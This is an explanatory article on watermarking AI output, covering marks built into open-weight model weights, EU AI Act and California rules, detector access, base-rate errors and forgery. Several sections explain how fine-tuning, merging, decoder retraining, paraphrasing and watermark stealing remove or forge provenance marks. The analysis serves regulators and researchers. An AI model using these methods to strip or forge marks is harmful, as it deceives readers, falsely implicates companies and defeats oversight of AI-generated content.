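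The text watermarks that Google and Anthropic use also depend on software outside the model, which adds the pattern as it draws each token from the model's scores. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that whoever downloads a model chooses this software. They can draw tokens from the model's own probabilities without adding a watermark.

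The developer can still change the weights before release so that the scores themselves favour a secret pattern. Any ordinary program that runs the model will then produce marked text, even if the user doesn't know about watermarks. Researchers have developed two main ways of doing this.

### Training a model to imitate a watermark

Gu and colleagues showed in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024) that a model can learn a watermark from another model, a method they called watermark distillation. The teacher is the original model, whose sampling software adds a watermark. The student starts as a copy of the original, and training adjusts its weights until it produces the teacher's marked probabilities without that software.

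Take the phrase "the landlord must", after which the model gives "return" 50%, "repay" 30% and "refund" 20%. Suppose only "refund" is on the green list and the watermark adds 2 to its score. The teacher's probabilities become 22%, 13% and 65%. Training then reduces the gap between teacher and student, which researchers measure with this formula:

KL = Σ q(v) · ln(q(v) / p(v))

q(v) is the teacher's marked probability for token v, and p(v) is the student's. Before training, the gap in this example is 0.47. It reaches zero when the student also gives "refund" 65%. Training adjusts the student to reduce this gap at millions of positions in many texts. Another version takes less computation and does not need the teacher's probabilities. The teacher writes many marked texts, and the student trains on them.

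The original watermark's detector still works and needs the secret key and the text, but not the model. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in this way. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector recognised 98.7% of the trained model's English texts and 95.8% of its answers to maths problems, compared with 100% when the sampling software applied the same watermark. Training took about four hours on four graphics processors, which is negligible for a company that trains its own models.

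The student model has to memorize the secret lists. If the green list depends only on the previous token, a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 lists to learn. SynthID-Text computes its seed from four tokens, which gives about 10¹⁸ possible combinations. A student could hardly learn them all. Scharff and colleagues leave SynthID to future work.

Some versions also reduce text quality. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test a distilled form of Aaronson's scheme because it badly degrades the text. The likely reason is that the scheme always picks the same token for a given key and context. In a provider's software, the context varies enough to hide this, and the software can skip marking when a context recurs. A student model that learns the scheme perfectly has no randomness left in its choice of tokens, so it tends to repeat itself. The scheme keeps token probabilities the same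 on average over all keys, but this helps little here because a published model contains only one key.

### Secret changes to the weights

A developer can also add secret numbers directly to the weights, without training. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ et al., 2024) proposes giving every token in the vocabulary a secret random number, positive or negative, which the model's last layer adds to the token's score. If "refund" gets +0.6, "repay" 0 and "return" −0.6, the probabilities in the example change to 39%, 32% and 29%. The detector adds up the secret numbers of the tokens in a text. In marked text, tokens with positive numbers appear more often than usual, so the total is higher than chance would produce.

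The secret numbers are the same at every position, so rewording one sentence does not change the score of the next. Christ and colleagues also proved that a user cannot remove the mark without ruining the text, under certain assumptions about what the user knows. When they made random changes to the weights, the detection rate did not fall to 50% until the quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100.

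Gloaguen and colleagues object that these assumptions are unrealistic because people modify models by training them on new text, not by changing weights at random. The method also adds a component to the last layer that prominent open-weight models normally lack, so a user can see and disable it.

GaussMark, which Block, Sekhari and Rakhlin published in 2025, avoids the extra component. The developer adds a little random noise, ε, to weights that already exist, for instance in one layer of the model. Detection uses the gradient, g, a list of numbers showing how much a small increase in each weight would raise the probability of the text:

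Z = (ε · g) / (σ · |g|)

Here σ is the typical size of the noise, and ε · g is the sum of each weight's noise multiplied by the matching entry in the gradient. Suppose the developer changed only two weights, by +0.02 and −0.01, with σ = 0.018. If the gradient for a text is (3, −1), raising the first weight and lowering the second makes the text more likely. The noise did both, so Z is 1.2. For a text with the gradient (−1, 2), Z is −1.0. Two weights are too few to show whether a text carries the mark, but a real layer has millions, and their small contributions add up.

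A person who writes without the key can match the noise only by chance. For such a text, Z follows the standard normal distribution whatever the topic or language, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. Unlike SynthID-Text's threshold, this one doesn't require experiments. However, the detector has to run the language model on every text it checks and calculate the gradient, which takes far more computation than counting green words.

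More noise makes the mark easier to detect but the writing worse. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, the median perplexity was 7.5 for both GaussMark and the method of Christ and colleagues, and 6.6 for a distilled green list. They measured only 100 texts per method, so the difference may not mean much. *MarkTune* (2025) starts from GaussMark and continues to train the model, rewarding it for a higher Z and penalising it for drifting away from good text. Its balance of quality and detection comes close to that of watermarks in the sampling software.

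These marks stay secret only if the developer keeps the original weights private, because the secret is the difference between the original and marked weights. A developer therefore cannot effectively mark a model it has already published. It can only publish a marked successor, while the unmarked version stays on thousands of computers.

### What ordinary modifications do to the mark

People rarely use an open-weight model exactly as its developer released it. To show how common edited versions are, Gloaguen and colleagues counted almost 200,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads. They call a mark durable if it stays detectable after the model is edited, and they tested four kinds of edits.

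Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero. Merging averages the weights of two related models to combine their capabilities, and fine-tuning continues training on new text, such as a company's documents.

The researchers marked Llama-2-7B with each method, modified it and had it generate 100 texts of 200 tokens. The table gives the share of texts the detector recognised at a false-positive rate of 5%.

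| Modification | Distilled green list | Christ and colleagues | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits per weight (NF4) | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Pruning of half the weights (SparseGPT) | 100% | not tested | 94% |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| Merge with 90% of the unmarked original | 4% | 35% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 500 steps | 75% | 67% | 69% |
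| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |

Quantization and pruning hardly affect the mark because both are designed to change the model's behaviour as little as possible, and the mark is part of that behaviour. Merging with an unmarked model dilutes it. With the method of Christ and colleagues, merging shrinks the secret numbers to sin((1 − t) · 90°) of their original size, where t is the weight of the unmarked model. An even merge leaves 71% of their size and a merge with t = 0.9 leaves 16%, which is why the detection rate drops from 93% to 35%.

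Only 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text brought detection below 50% for all three methods. Human writers choose words without regard to the secret key, so each training step on their text moves the model's probabilities a little closer to unmarked ones. People who fine-tune a model can therefore weaken its mark without knowing it has one.

The letting agent's property-software firm would probably fine-tune its model on tenancy law. Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on German text and on maths, then measured detection by topic at a false-positive rate of 1%. The detection rate was about 98% before fine-tuning. Afterwards it was between 15% and 25% on the topic of the new data and between 28% and 40% on other topics. The firm's chatbot would therefore lose most of its mark in the answers about deposits that it was built to write, and might keep a little more of it in an off-topic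 poem.

More recent methods have the same weakness. *OpenStamp* (2026) places the mark in the layer that converts the model's internal state into scores. In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) tested this method on two models with seven billion weights each. After quantization to 8 bits or pruning of 30% of the weights, the detector still recognised between 85.6% and 94.8% of the texts. They then fine-tuned the models for 500 steps with LoRA, a popular technique that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The detection rate fell to 28.8% on Llama-2-7B and 11.6% on Mistral-7B.

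Shekhar and colleagues also found no false positives among 500 unmarked texts per model, but this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or 600 false alarms in 100,000 unmarked texts. Their formula for predicting how much evidence fine-tuning destroys on average is more useful to developers, and its predictions matched the measurements on both models. A developer could use such a formula to estimate the loss before releasing a model.

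### Attempts to make the mark last

More training on marked text helps the mark survive later fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues increased the distillation text for the small model GPT-2 from about 40 million tokens to 9 billion, then fine-tuned the model on web text for 2,500 steps. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector recognised 63% of the model's texts, compared with 47% after the shorter training. After fine-tuning on maths, it recognised 81% instead of 48%.

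They also trained a model from scratch only on marked probabilities. It kept more of its mark after fine-tuning on maths (91%) but less after fine-tuning on web text (57%). Their explanation is that this model had never seen unmarked text before, so what it learned from the maths data did not spread to its other writing. Doing the same with a large modern model would be expensive, and they do not know whether the results would hold.

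During distillation, Scharff and colleagues prepare the model for later merging. At each training step, the software temporarily merges the student with the unmarked original in random proportions, measures how well the merged model imitates the watermark and adjusts the student accordingly. After merging by the method in the table, the detection rate was on average 25 percentage points higher than with ordinary distillation, and up to 51 points higher. Text quality and detection before merging were about the same with both methods. Training took about six hours on eight processors, three times the computing time of ordinary distillation.

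This solves a real problem, because people have published more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. Scharff and colleagues also merged models that people might plausibly combine, such as one fine-tuned on maths and one on German. The merged model had a stronger mark than either parent, so merging recovered part of what fine-tuning had destroyed. This did not happen with ordinary distillation. GaussMark, which the new training does not cover, fell from about 89% to 34% when the models were merged in equal parts.

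The method still has two limits. The researchers tested it only on models with three and eight billion weights, which are small by current standards, and it does not prevent the initial loss from fine-tuning. *MarkTune* describes its method as very robust to modifications of the weights, but its developers chose which modifications to test.

### Marks in image generators

Open weights make marking difficult even for images, which have room for a stronger mark than short or low-entropy texts do. When Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, its reference software added an invisible watermark to each image after the model generated it. Any other program running the same weights could skip that step.

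Fernandez and colleagues at Meta moved the mark into the model in *The Stable Signature* (2023). An image generator of this type first produces a compressed version of the picture, which a part called the decoder turns into pixels. The researchers fine-tuned the decoder so that every picture it produced contained a 48-bit message that a separate program could read. An unmarked picture has a one-in-two chance of matching each bit, so about one in three million would match at least 41 of the 48. The detector recognised more than 90% of marked pictures even after cropping to a tenth of their content, with a false-positive rate below one in a million.

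No text watermark comes close to that, but the mark depended on the user not modifying the decoder. A year later, Yuepeng Hu and colleagues reported in *Stable Signature is Unstable* that further training of the decoder removed the mark while the pictures looked as good as before. If the letting agent's picture of the living room came from such a modified model, it never had a watermark for a screenshot or cropping to remove.

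### Who has to mark under the AI Act

The AI Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but the exemption does not extend to Article 50. An open-source chatbot or image program therefore has to mark its output like any other.

However, the marking duty applies to systems, and a file of weights is only a model. According to a recital of the Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission says that people who publish open-source models or other components that are not themselves AI systems have no duty under Article 50, but it encourages them to mark at the model level where this is proportionate and feasible. The duty therefore first falls on whoever turns the weights into a system.

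| What happens | Who has to ensure that the output carries a mark |
|---|---|
| A developer publishes weights and nothing else | Nobody yet |
| The developer offers its own chat app based on the model | The developer |
| The property-software firm builds a chatbot on the weights and sells it | The firm |
| The letting agency builds an assistant on the weights for its own staff | The agency |
| A company fine-tunes another provider's system and offers it under its own name | The company, for the new version |

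The agency is on this list because the Commission treats an organisation as a provider if it develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name for its own use. The agency would then have the duties of both a provider and a deployer, although it has never sold software.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a free desktop program comes without a model and lets its user choose one from the internet. The program's publisher and the model's developer could each argue that they supply only a component, which would leave the user as the only person who combined the two. The Act's exemption for purely personal use applies only to deployers, so a hobbyist who assembles a system for private use might in theory have to mark its output, though authorities are unlikely to pursue this.

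Open weights are not much of an obstacle for a firm that wants to comply. The property-software firm runs the sampling software itself, so it can use the public version of SynthID-Text with its own key. The Commission accepts marks added at the level of the model, during generation or afterwards, and lets providers use third-party solutions. The firm does not need a mark in the weights, because such a mark matters mainly when the person running the model does not bother to add one or does not want to.

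The Commission mentions one further route to marks in the model itself. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, the most capable ones, to reduce those risks, and marking "may, where appropriate" form part of their measures. The developer and the authorities can consider this option, but it does not require a mark in published weights.

### From the first draft of the Code to the final version

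According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the Code, from December 2025, suggested that open-weight models should carry structural marks encoded in the weights during training, to make compliance easier for the companies that build on them. Freshfields notes that the final Code softened the requirements for model-level marking.

Developers that offer a model separately from any system can now sign the Code voluntarily, and its commitments then apply to the model. Signatories who provide models are "encouraged" to watermark at the model level and to supply a detector before release, but the final text does not require marks in the weights.

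A developer that follows this advice might still publish weights without a mark. Bontcheva and colleagues use "model watermarking" for marks that a system adds while generating its output. With a downloaded model, any such marking happens on the user's computer, in software the user has chosen.

The Code's robustness tests have a similar gap, because they cover changes to the content but not to the model. A developer could pass them all with a mark that disappears after 500 steps of fine-tuning. The property-software firm would still have to test its own chatbot before putting it on the market. It should notice the loss if it tests the fine-tuned version, but the Code lets it rely on the developer's results instead if the developer's solution complies.

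The measurements gave the drafters good reason to back away from a compulsory mark. Such a mark would have somewhat reduced the quality of the models' text and, because ordinary fine-tuning destroys it, given downstream companies false confidence. The argument is weaker for people who run a model unchanged or only quantize it, as many private users do. A mark in the weights would survive almost intact in their text, and nothing else in the current rules provides for marking that text.

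### Which open-weight developers have signed

The part of the Code for providers had 103 signatories on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, all of which have published open weights. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Nvidia and Stability AI are not on the list.

The missing names matter because they include the developers of Qwen (Alibaba), Kimi (Moonshot) and the DeepSeek models, which are the three examples Scharff and colleagues give of how capable open models have become. A developer that has not signed still has to mark the output of its own chat app if it offers the app in the EU, and the authorities of different member states will each assess whether its solution is adequate. It has no such duty for the bare weights, whether or not it has signed.

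Signing the EU code of practice does not show that a company marks the output of its downloadable models either. Meta's announcement, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), mentions increasingly photorealistic media and a research demo that helps people find out whether Meta AI made an image. Neither concerns text that someone generates with Llama at home. Google has published SynthID-Text as software that works with open models, including its own Gemma, but the person running the model has to switch it on.

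There is little public evidence that any popular open-weight text model has a mark in its weights. To study such marks, researchers have had to add them themselves, and Scharff and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 as their unmarked starting points. Both models are older than the legal duty to mark, so newer releases may differ.

Outsiders could look for such marks more easily in an open-weight model than in a closed one. Desyatirikov had to ask Claude repeatedly to choose a fruit in order to estimate the probabilities, whereas anyone with a model's weights can read them directly. Gloaguen and colleagues note that a distilled watermark is as easy to discover without the key as the watermark it imitates. Nobody has shown a practical way to discover GaussMark from its output, although Gloaguen and colleagues stress that this doesn't guarantee it can't be done.

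Detecting a mark would also reveal less if the model is open. The developer of a closed system can say that marked text came from its own service, where it may have filters and usage records. With published weights, anyone can produce marked text without the developer's knowledge, including text that the developer's service would refuse to write. An investigator could then use the mark to identify the model but not who ran it.

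### California's rules on licences and hosting

California's law addresses modification after release, which the EU rules leave almost entirely to the next company in the chain. The law can apply to only one of the letting agent's AI tools, the image generator.

A provider that licenses such a system to another company must require by contract that the company preserve the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If the provider learns that the company has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the company must then stop using the system. A provider that breaks the law risks a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

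A duty to revoke licences works well between two companies that know each other. If an advertising agency licenses an image generator and removes the disclosure, the provider can cut off its access. With downloaded weights, the provider often does not know who has a copy, and the duty begins only when it knows about a modification. Revoking the licence would not delete the files, so the provider would have to identify the user and sue.

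The rule also conflicts with common open-source licences. Apache 2.0, which many developers use to publish their models, grants an expressly irrevocable copyright licence and does not let the developer dictate what users do with the software. A provider with more than a million users cannot meet the Californian requirement under this licence as it stands, so it would have to write its own licence or keep its weights private. The EU Code avoids the problem because a note in the documentation is enough for open-source systems.

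From 1 January 2027, AB 853 prohibits hosting platforms from knowingly making available a generative AI system that does not place the required disclosures in its output. Hosting platforms are websites or apps from which Californians can download the source code or weights of such a system. The EU has no such rule, since Article 50 imposes duties only on providers and deployers, and a website that merely distributes somebody else's weights is neither.

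The duty will be hard to apply because the software around a model, not the weights file, usually adds the disclosure, as it did with Stable Diffusion in 2022. On a strict reading, a platform would have to remove most image models that come without such software, and perhaps also those that come with it, since users can replace that software. A more lenient reading would accept any model whose official software adds the disclosure. It is also unclear whether the duty covers systems below the threshold of a million monthly users, whose providers do not have to add disclosures. If it does not, most models on a site such as Hugging Face fall outside it, including the small fine-tuned versions that are most likely to have lost their mark.

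The word "knowingly" narrows the duty further. A platform with hundreds of thousands of models cannot test each one, and the law does not require it to. It would probably have to act when somebody reports a model, or when the uploader advertises that the model produces pictures without marks. That would make such models harder to find on the large platforms, but it would not affect copies that people have already downloaded or that they exchange elsewhere.

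## Who can check a mark, and what a regulator can prove

The tenant who received the email about her deposit suspects that a chatbot wrote it. She complains to the national authority that enforces the AI Act, which submits the email to every detector it has access to, but none finds a mark.

### An email without a mark

A detector may find no watermark in an email because the agent wrote it. But each detector looks for the pattern of one provider's secret key, so Anthropic's detector finds nothing in an answer from Gemini, even though both companies use versions of SynthID-Text. Anthropic says its key can only show how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text. The key cannot confirm that a person wrote it or recognise another company's AI. The chatbot might also run on an open-weight model whose operator never switched on a watermark, or on an older Claude model at a low temperature.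 Or the agent might have reworded the answer, or put it through a translation tool whose output the Commission exempts from marking.

The detector may also have missed a mark that is there. According to OpenAI's figures, which Rijo reported in October, its detector recognises about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Changing 25% of the words lowers the detection rate to 17%. If the authority initially thought there was a 50% chance that a 200-token message was marked ChatGPT output, a negative result lowers that probability to 17%, or to 46% if the sender had changed a quarter of the words. A negative result doesn't make it any less likely that another AI system wrote the message.

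An authority can find out much more about an AI system than about a single text. Article 50(2) places a duty on providers, so the authority can put 500 questions to the property-software firm's chatbot and run the 200-token answers, whose origin it knows, through the detector for the firm's mark. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about five answers would test positive if the chatbot were unmarked, and about 400 if it were marked as well as OpenAI reports.

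A detector that combined the answers would find even a very faint mark. By the formula used for short answers, 100,000 tokens are enough to detect an average bias of about 0.006, close to what a watermark achieves in almost completely predictable text.

The authority should mix human-written texts into the sample without telling the company that runs the detector which ones they are. Otherwise it would have to rely on the company's claim that the detector works. The test shows whether the chatbot marks its answers now. The authority would need the firm's records to find out whether the chatbot did so when the agent sent the email.

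### Who may use the detectors

The AI Act requires AI output to be detectable but does not specify who must be able to detect it. The Code by Bontcheva and colleagues makes open access the default, so signatories have to provide a free means of detection, which can be a published specification, a program or an online service. The general public must be able to check any content it may see. If the service is expensive to run, providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to someone who submits very many requests.

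For free-form text, however, signatories may restrict the watermark detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups. The tenant is not one of these experts, so she depends on the authority or a journalist to check the email for her. The restriction is supposed to end when more reliable detectors become the state of the art, but the Code sets no date.

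Providers have used this exception. Anyone can check a file for Anthropic's signed metadata with the free Claude Content Checker, but Anthropic offers its text detector only in a private preview. Organisations of the kinds listed in the Code can apply, as can selected companies that have to check the marks on their own Claude output. The property-software firm could be one of those companies if its chatbot runs on Claude. OpenAI has public tools for recognising its images and audio, but is giving researchers access to its text detector first.

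Scott Aaronson, who proposed the idea behind these watermarks, told EUobserver that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools (Byrne 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise …*). The article appeared on 2 December, the day the transition period ended.

There are good reasons to be cautious about giving the public access to detectors. A person may read a positive result on a short, edited text as proof of AI authorship, when it is only weak evidence. OpenAI cited the risk of false accusations in 2024, when it explained why it had not released its watermark. Unlimited queries also weaken security, because someone can keep rewording a text until the mark disappears, or use the results to learn which words the key favours. The Code therefore encourages signatories to limit the number of queries.

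Delbianco and colleagues, however, see a problem with incentives. A provider may restrict access to its detector because the detector is unreliable, but the provider also decides how much to invest in improving it. A better detector would cost money and remove the reason for keeping it private. Meanwhile, people without access may turn to commercial software that guesses from style, which can mislead them more.

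The Code protects the ability to check old texts. If a signatory replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise content marked earlier. A signatory that closes down without a replacement must hand its detector to the authorities. This could matter in a court case about an email several years old.

### One query for many providers

In August, IPTC noted that fact-checkers had to upload an image to each AI company's system in turn. Text has the same problem. *Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) warns that one provider's verification system may not detect another's watermark, so the spread of proprietary marks would conflict with the Act's interoperability requirement.

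Metadata already has a common standard in C2PA. For watermarks, the Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to implement at least one solution, and it describes three:

- a standard access method, through which a program can send a text to the right detectors and interpret their answers
- a signpost in the content that anyone can read and that names the detector to use
- a joint detector, run by a group of signatories that any other signatory can join

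Signatories may also choose another solution that works comparably well. None of the options requires them to share their keys.

A standard access method for text detectors increases false alarms when a program checks a text with many of them. If a program sends a human-written email to 50 detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance that at least one reports a mark is about 40%. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, and would then miss more marked text.

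A signpost avoids this because only one detector has to run. An image has room for a second mark, but in plain text the signpost would have to be another pattern in the choice of words, and a 300-word answer has hardly any entropy to spare for that. Under the Code, the solution must not make the other watermarks less robust. A signpost that everybody can read is also easier to remove or imitate.

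There is little public sign of progress. According to CADE, two task forces of signatories were due to start work in September 2026. In the same month, Nemecek and colleagues wrote that the providers had no shared detection interface. Souverain found that research on text watermarks had hardly dealt with interoperability either.

### How many positive results are wrong

If a detector has a false-positive rate of 1%, it wrongly flags 10,000 out of a million human-written texts. How much a positive result is worth depends on how many of the texts being checked actually have the mark. If π is that share, t the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the probability that a flagged text really has the mark is:

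πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The table uses OpenAI's figures for unedited 200-token passages, a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, for a million texts.

| Share of texts with the mark | Marked texts found | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | Share of positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
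| 0.1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but the collection of texts differs, so the same positive result can be convincing on a website full of chatbot output and nearly worthless in a newspaper's archive from 2015. The first column gives the share of texts with this provider's mark. Output from other companies' models counts as unmarked, so the share can be low even where AI wrote most of the texts.

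Editing makes positive results rarer and less reliable. When senders change a quarter of the words, the detector finds 17% of marked texts and still wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. If 1% of all texts are marked, only 15% of positive results are correct.

A stricter threshold makes positive results more reliable but misses more marked texts. At a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, the detector would wrongly flag 99 texts in the third row instead of 9,900. If the scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for marked and unmarked texts, the detection rate would fall from 80% to about 29%, so the detector would find 2,900 marked texts instead of 8,000. Of its positive results, 97% would be right. The stricter threshold is clearly better for a university that may expel a student, but a ratings website that is only choosing which reviews to read more closely might prefer the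 lower one.

### A student with a marked essay

The tenant also studies at a university, and universities can apply for access to Claude's detector. She writes an essay in Polish and asks Claude to translate it into English, so the version she hands in has a watermark. The university runs the detector, gets a positive result and accuses her of having AI write the essay.

If a student writes an essay and has Claude translate it, a detector can correctly find Claude's mark, but it would be wrong to accuse her of having Claude write the essay, because the argument is her own. Whether she was allowed to use Claude for translation depends on the university's rules. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that Claude's mark can flag a text the model only proofread, which the Act exempts from marking, while a publisher can put out a fully AI-written article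 without a label. The comparison is a little unfair, since an article written by Claude also has the invisible mark, and light proofreading seldom leaves enough of it to detect. But ordinary readers can't check either text, so the mark mainly affects people whose universities or employers have access to the detector.

Another student may have written her essay without AI and be one of the 1% wrongly flagged. The detector's result would be the same in her case. Running it again would not help, because the same text gets the same score. Her earlier drafts, the document's version history and a conversation about the essay would be much better evidence.

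The Code's signatories must provide, on request, a digitally signed result with a hash of the submitted text, an identifier for the detector and the time. This prevents a dispute about which version the university checked. The student cannot learn from it how high the score was or how often the detector is wrong about essays like hers. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the provider sets the threshold, decides who may use the detector and handles disputes about its results. Someone challenging an attribution can use only the tools of the company that made the attribution.

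### Forged marks

A positive result can also come from a forged mark. Souverain mentions people who might spread hateful text with a company's mark to discredit the company. Jovanović and colleagues showed in *Watermark Stealing* (2024) that such forgery is possible in principle. An attacker sends many requests to a marked model, estimates which word choices the watermark favours, and then produces text that the detector accepts.

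Someone who has a real marked answer doesn't need to learn the pattern. Suppose the chatbot wrote that the tenant "does not have to pay for normal wear", and the agent deletes "not" and adjusts the grammar. This changes the scores of only a few tokens out of 400, so a detector that recognised the original will almost certainly recognise the altered version. The result then links a false statement to a company whose system wrote the opposite.

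The Code requires signatories to test whether someone has modified a mark to misrepresent the origin of the content. But a text watermark robust enough to survive a new greeting will also survive the removal of a "not", because the detector measures word choices, not their meaning. Signed metadata would expose the change, since the hash would no longer match, but the email has no metadata. A positive result is therefore evidence about most of the wording, not about any particular sentence.

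### A verdict with three answers

Delbianco and colleagues propose a way of reporting results that leaves room for doubt. The provider first collects two sets of comparison texts of the same kind as the disputed one, for example English essays of 800 to 1,000 tokens. One set has the mark and the other does not, and records of how each text came about must establish this. For a disputed text with score s, the software calculates two values:

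p₀ = (1 + number of unmarked texts that score s or higher) / (number of unmarked texts + 1)

p₁ = (1 + number of marked texts that score s or lower) / (number of marked texts + 1)

If p₀ is very small, the text would be unusual for an unmarked one. If p₁ is very small, it would be unusual for a marked one. The provider sets a separate limit for each, and in their simulation these are 1% for p₀ and 10% for p₁, since a false accusation does more harm than a missed mark. Here is how it works with 499 texts in each set:

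| Unmarked texts that score as high | p₀ | Marked texts that score as low | p₁ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 120 | 24% | Mark supported |
| 9 | 2% | 59 | 12% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 40% | 4 | 1% | Mark not supported |

In the second row, the score is a little unusual for an unmarked text, but not unusual enough to rule out that the text is unmarked. Occasionally both values fall below their limits, which means the text fits neither set. The verdict is then also inconclusive, and the provider should check whether it used the wrong version of the detector or somebody tampered with the text.

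The advantage is a proven limit on errors: on average, at most 1% of unmarked texts like those in the comparison set will receive the verdict "mark supported", whatever the shape of the score distribution. But the smallest possible value of p₀ with n unmarked texts is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit requires at least 99 of them. A university that wants a limit of one in 10,000 would need at least 9,999 comparable unmarked essays.

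The limit is also an average over many possible comparison sets. In the simulation, with 500 texts in each set, the actual false-attribution rate varied around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. A detector certified at 1% might therefore have an actual rate of 1.5%. The guarantee fails if the disputed text differs from the comparison texts because it is in another language or someone has edited it.

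Delbianco and colleagues propose recording all this in two documents. Before releasing a system, the provider would draw up a certificate, a technical record with no official status under EU law. It would list the versions, languages, text lengths, entropy levels and kinds of editing tested, along with the error rates and the cases in which detection failed. Each check would then produce a signed report giving the two values, their limits, the verdict and whether the text falls within the certified range. This would be much more useful to the student than the Code's minimum, because if her translated essay were outside that range, the result would have to be reported as inconclusive.

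They also insist that a report must never present a score as the probability that AI wrote the text. Anthropic is less strict in the explanation of its watermark, where it writes that one can "assign a probability" that Claude generated a text. As the table of base rates shows, such a probability requires an assumption about how common marked texts are, and a provider cannot know this for a particular university. The university's rules or the law determine who has to prove what, regardless of the verdict.

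### What outsiders cannot verify

The proposal assumes that providers measure honestly. Nemecek and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can currently check this, and that this lack of verification is a worse governance failure than any flaw in watermarking. They grouped the claims that users and companies made in August according to the evidence that would settle them.

Outsiders can test some claims without the provider's help. Anthropic says Claude's text contains no hidden characters, for example, and anyone can check this. Inspections so far have found none. Testing other claims requires access that only the provider can grant. To measure how much editing the mark withstands, researchers need a detector that returns a score instead of a yes or no.

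The hardest claim to check is Anthropic's statement that nobody can trace the watermark to a person or organisation. The published SynthID-Text method does not encode any identifying information, but a provider could give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by trying all the keys. The text would look no different, so no outside experiment could prove that a provider does this or that it doesn't.

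Nemecek and colleagues derive five requirements from these gaps:

| Requirement | Who has to act | What outsiders could then check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish pairs of answers with and without the mark, and a detector that returns its score | Each provider | Quality, robustness, and how often human text that AI edited gets flagged |
| Disclose the watermark's settings, including any entropy cutoff and the share of output below it | Each provider | Whether code and short answers have a mark at all |
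| Allow audits of keys and detectors, with an independent way to dispute a result | An accredited auditor, which does not exist yet | Whether keys identify customers, and how often the detector is wrong |
| Agree on a test protocol, with results for each language and type of content | Standards bodies or the Commission | How providers compare |
| Create a common interface for detectors | The providers together | Text that has passed through several models |

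Publishing the settings should not make the mark easier to remove, because the successful attacks, such as paraphrasing, do not use them. Setting up an auditor would be harder, but some watermarks could reduce the need for one. In publicly detectable schemes, anyone can check a text with a public key, but only the provider, who holds the private key, can create the mark. Neither SynthID-Text nor any of the available detectors works this way.

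In September, Nemecek and colleagues wrote that no provider had published its detector's calibration. OpenAI has since published figures on detection and editing that partly address this complaint. But OpenAI made the measurements itself, and its two numbers for 200-token passages fall far short of the detailed results the researchers asked for.

### Detecting AI text without a mark

Classifiers look for traces that a model leaves unintentionally, such as frequent use of certain phrases. Anthropic names Pangram as one such classifier and mentions how often AI models use the word "quietly". Unlike a watermark detector, a classifier needs no key and no cooperation from the provider, so it can be used on text from open-weight models and from companies that ignore the law.

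How well it can possibly work depends on how different human and machine writing are. Sadasivan and colleagues expressed this as a limit, which Delbianco and colleagues cite:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

Here the AUROC compares AI texts with human ones. The total variation distance, d, is 0 if people and the model are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

| d | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
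|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column follows from the definition of d, since no detector's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than d. As models learn to write more like people, d falls, and better software cannot raise the limit. This does not show that today's classifiers are bad, because nobody knows d for current models. In addition, d is larger for long texts, which contain more differences to detect. A watermark increases d by adding a difference that only the holder of the key can detect, although editing the text reduces that difference.

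The evidence on accuracy varies in age and quality. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 for low accuracy. In the same year, Liang and colleagues found that classifiers wrongly flagged non-native English writers at elevated rates, apparently because a limited vocabulary makes text more predictable. People can also evade these classifiers by paraphrasing or by asking the model for a different style. Today's commercial classifiers may well be better, but the Code's drafters still considered them too immature in June 2026, so signatories who offer them may restrict the results to experts.

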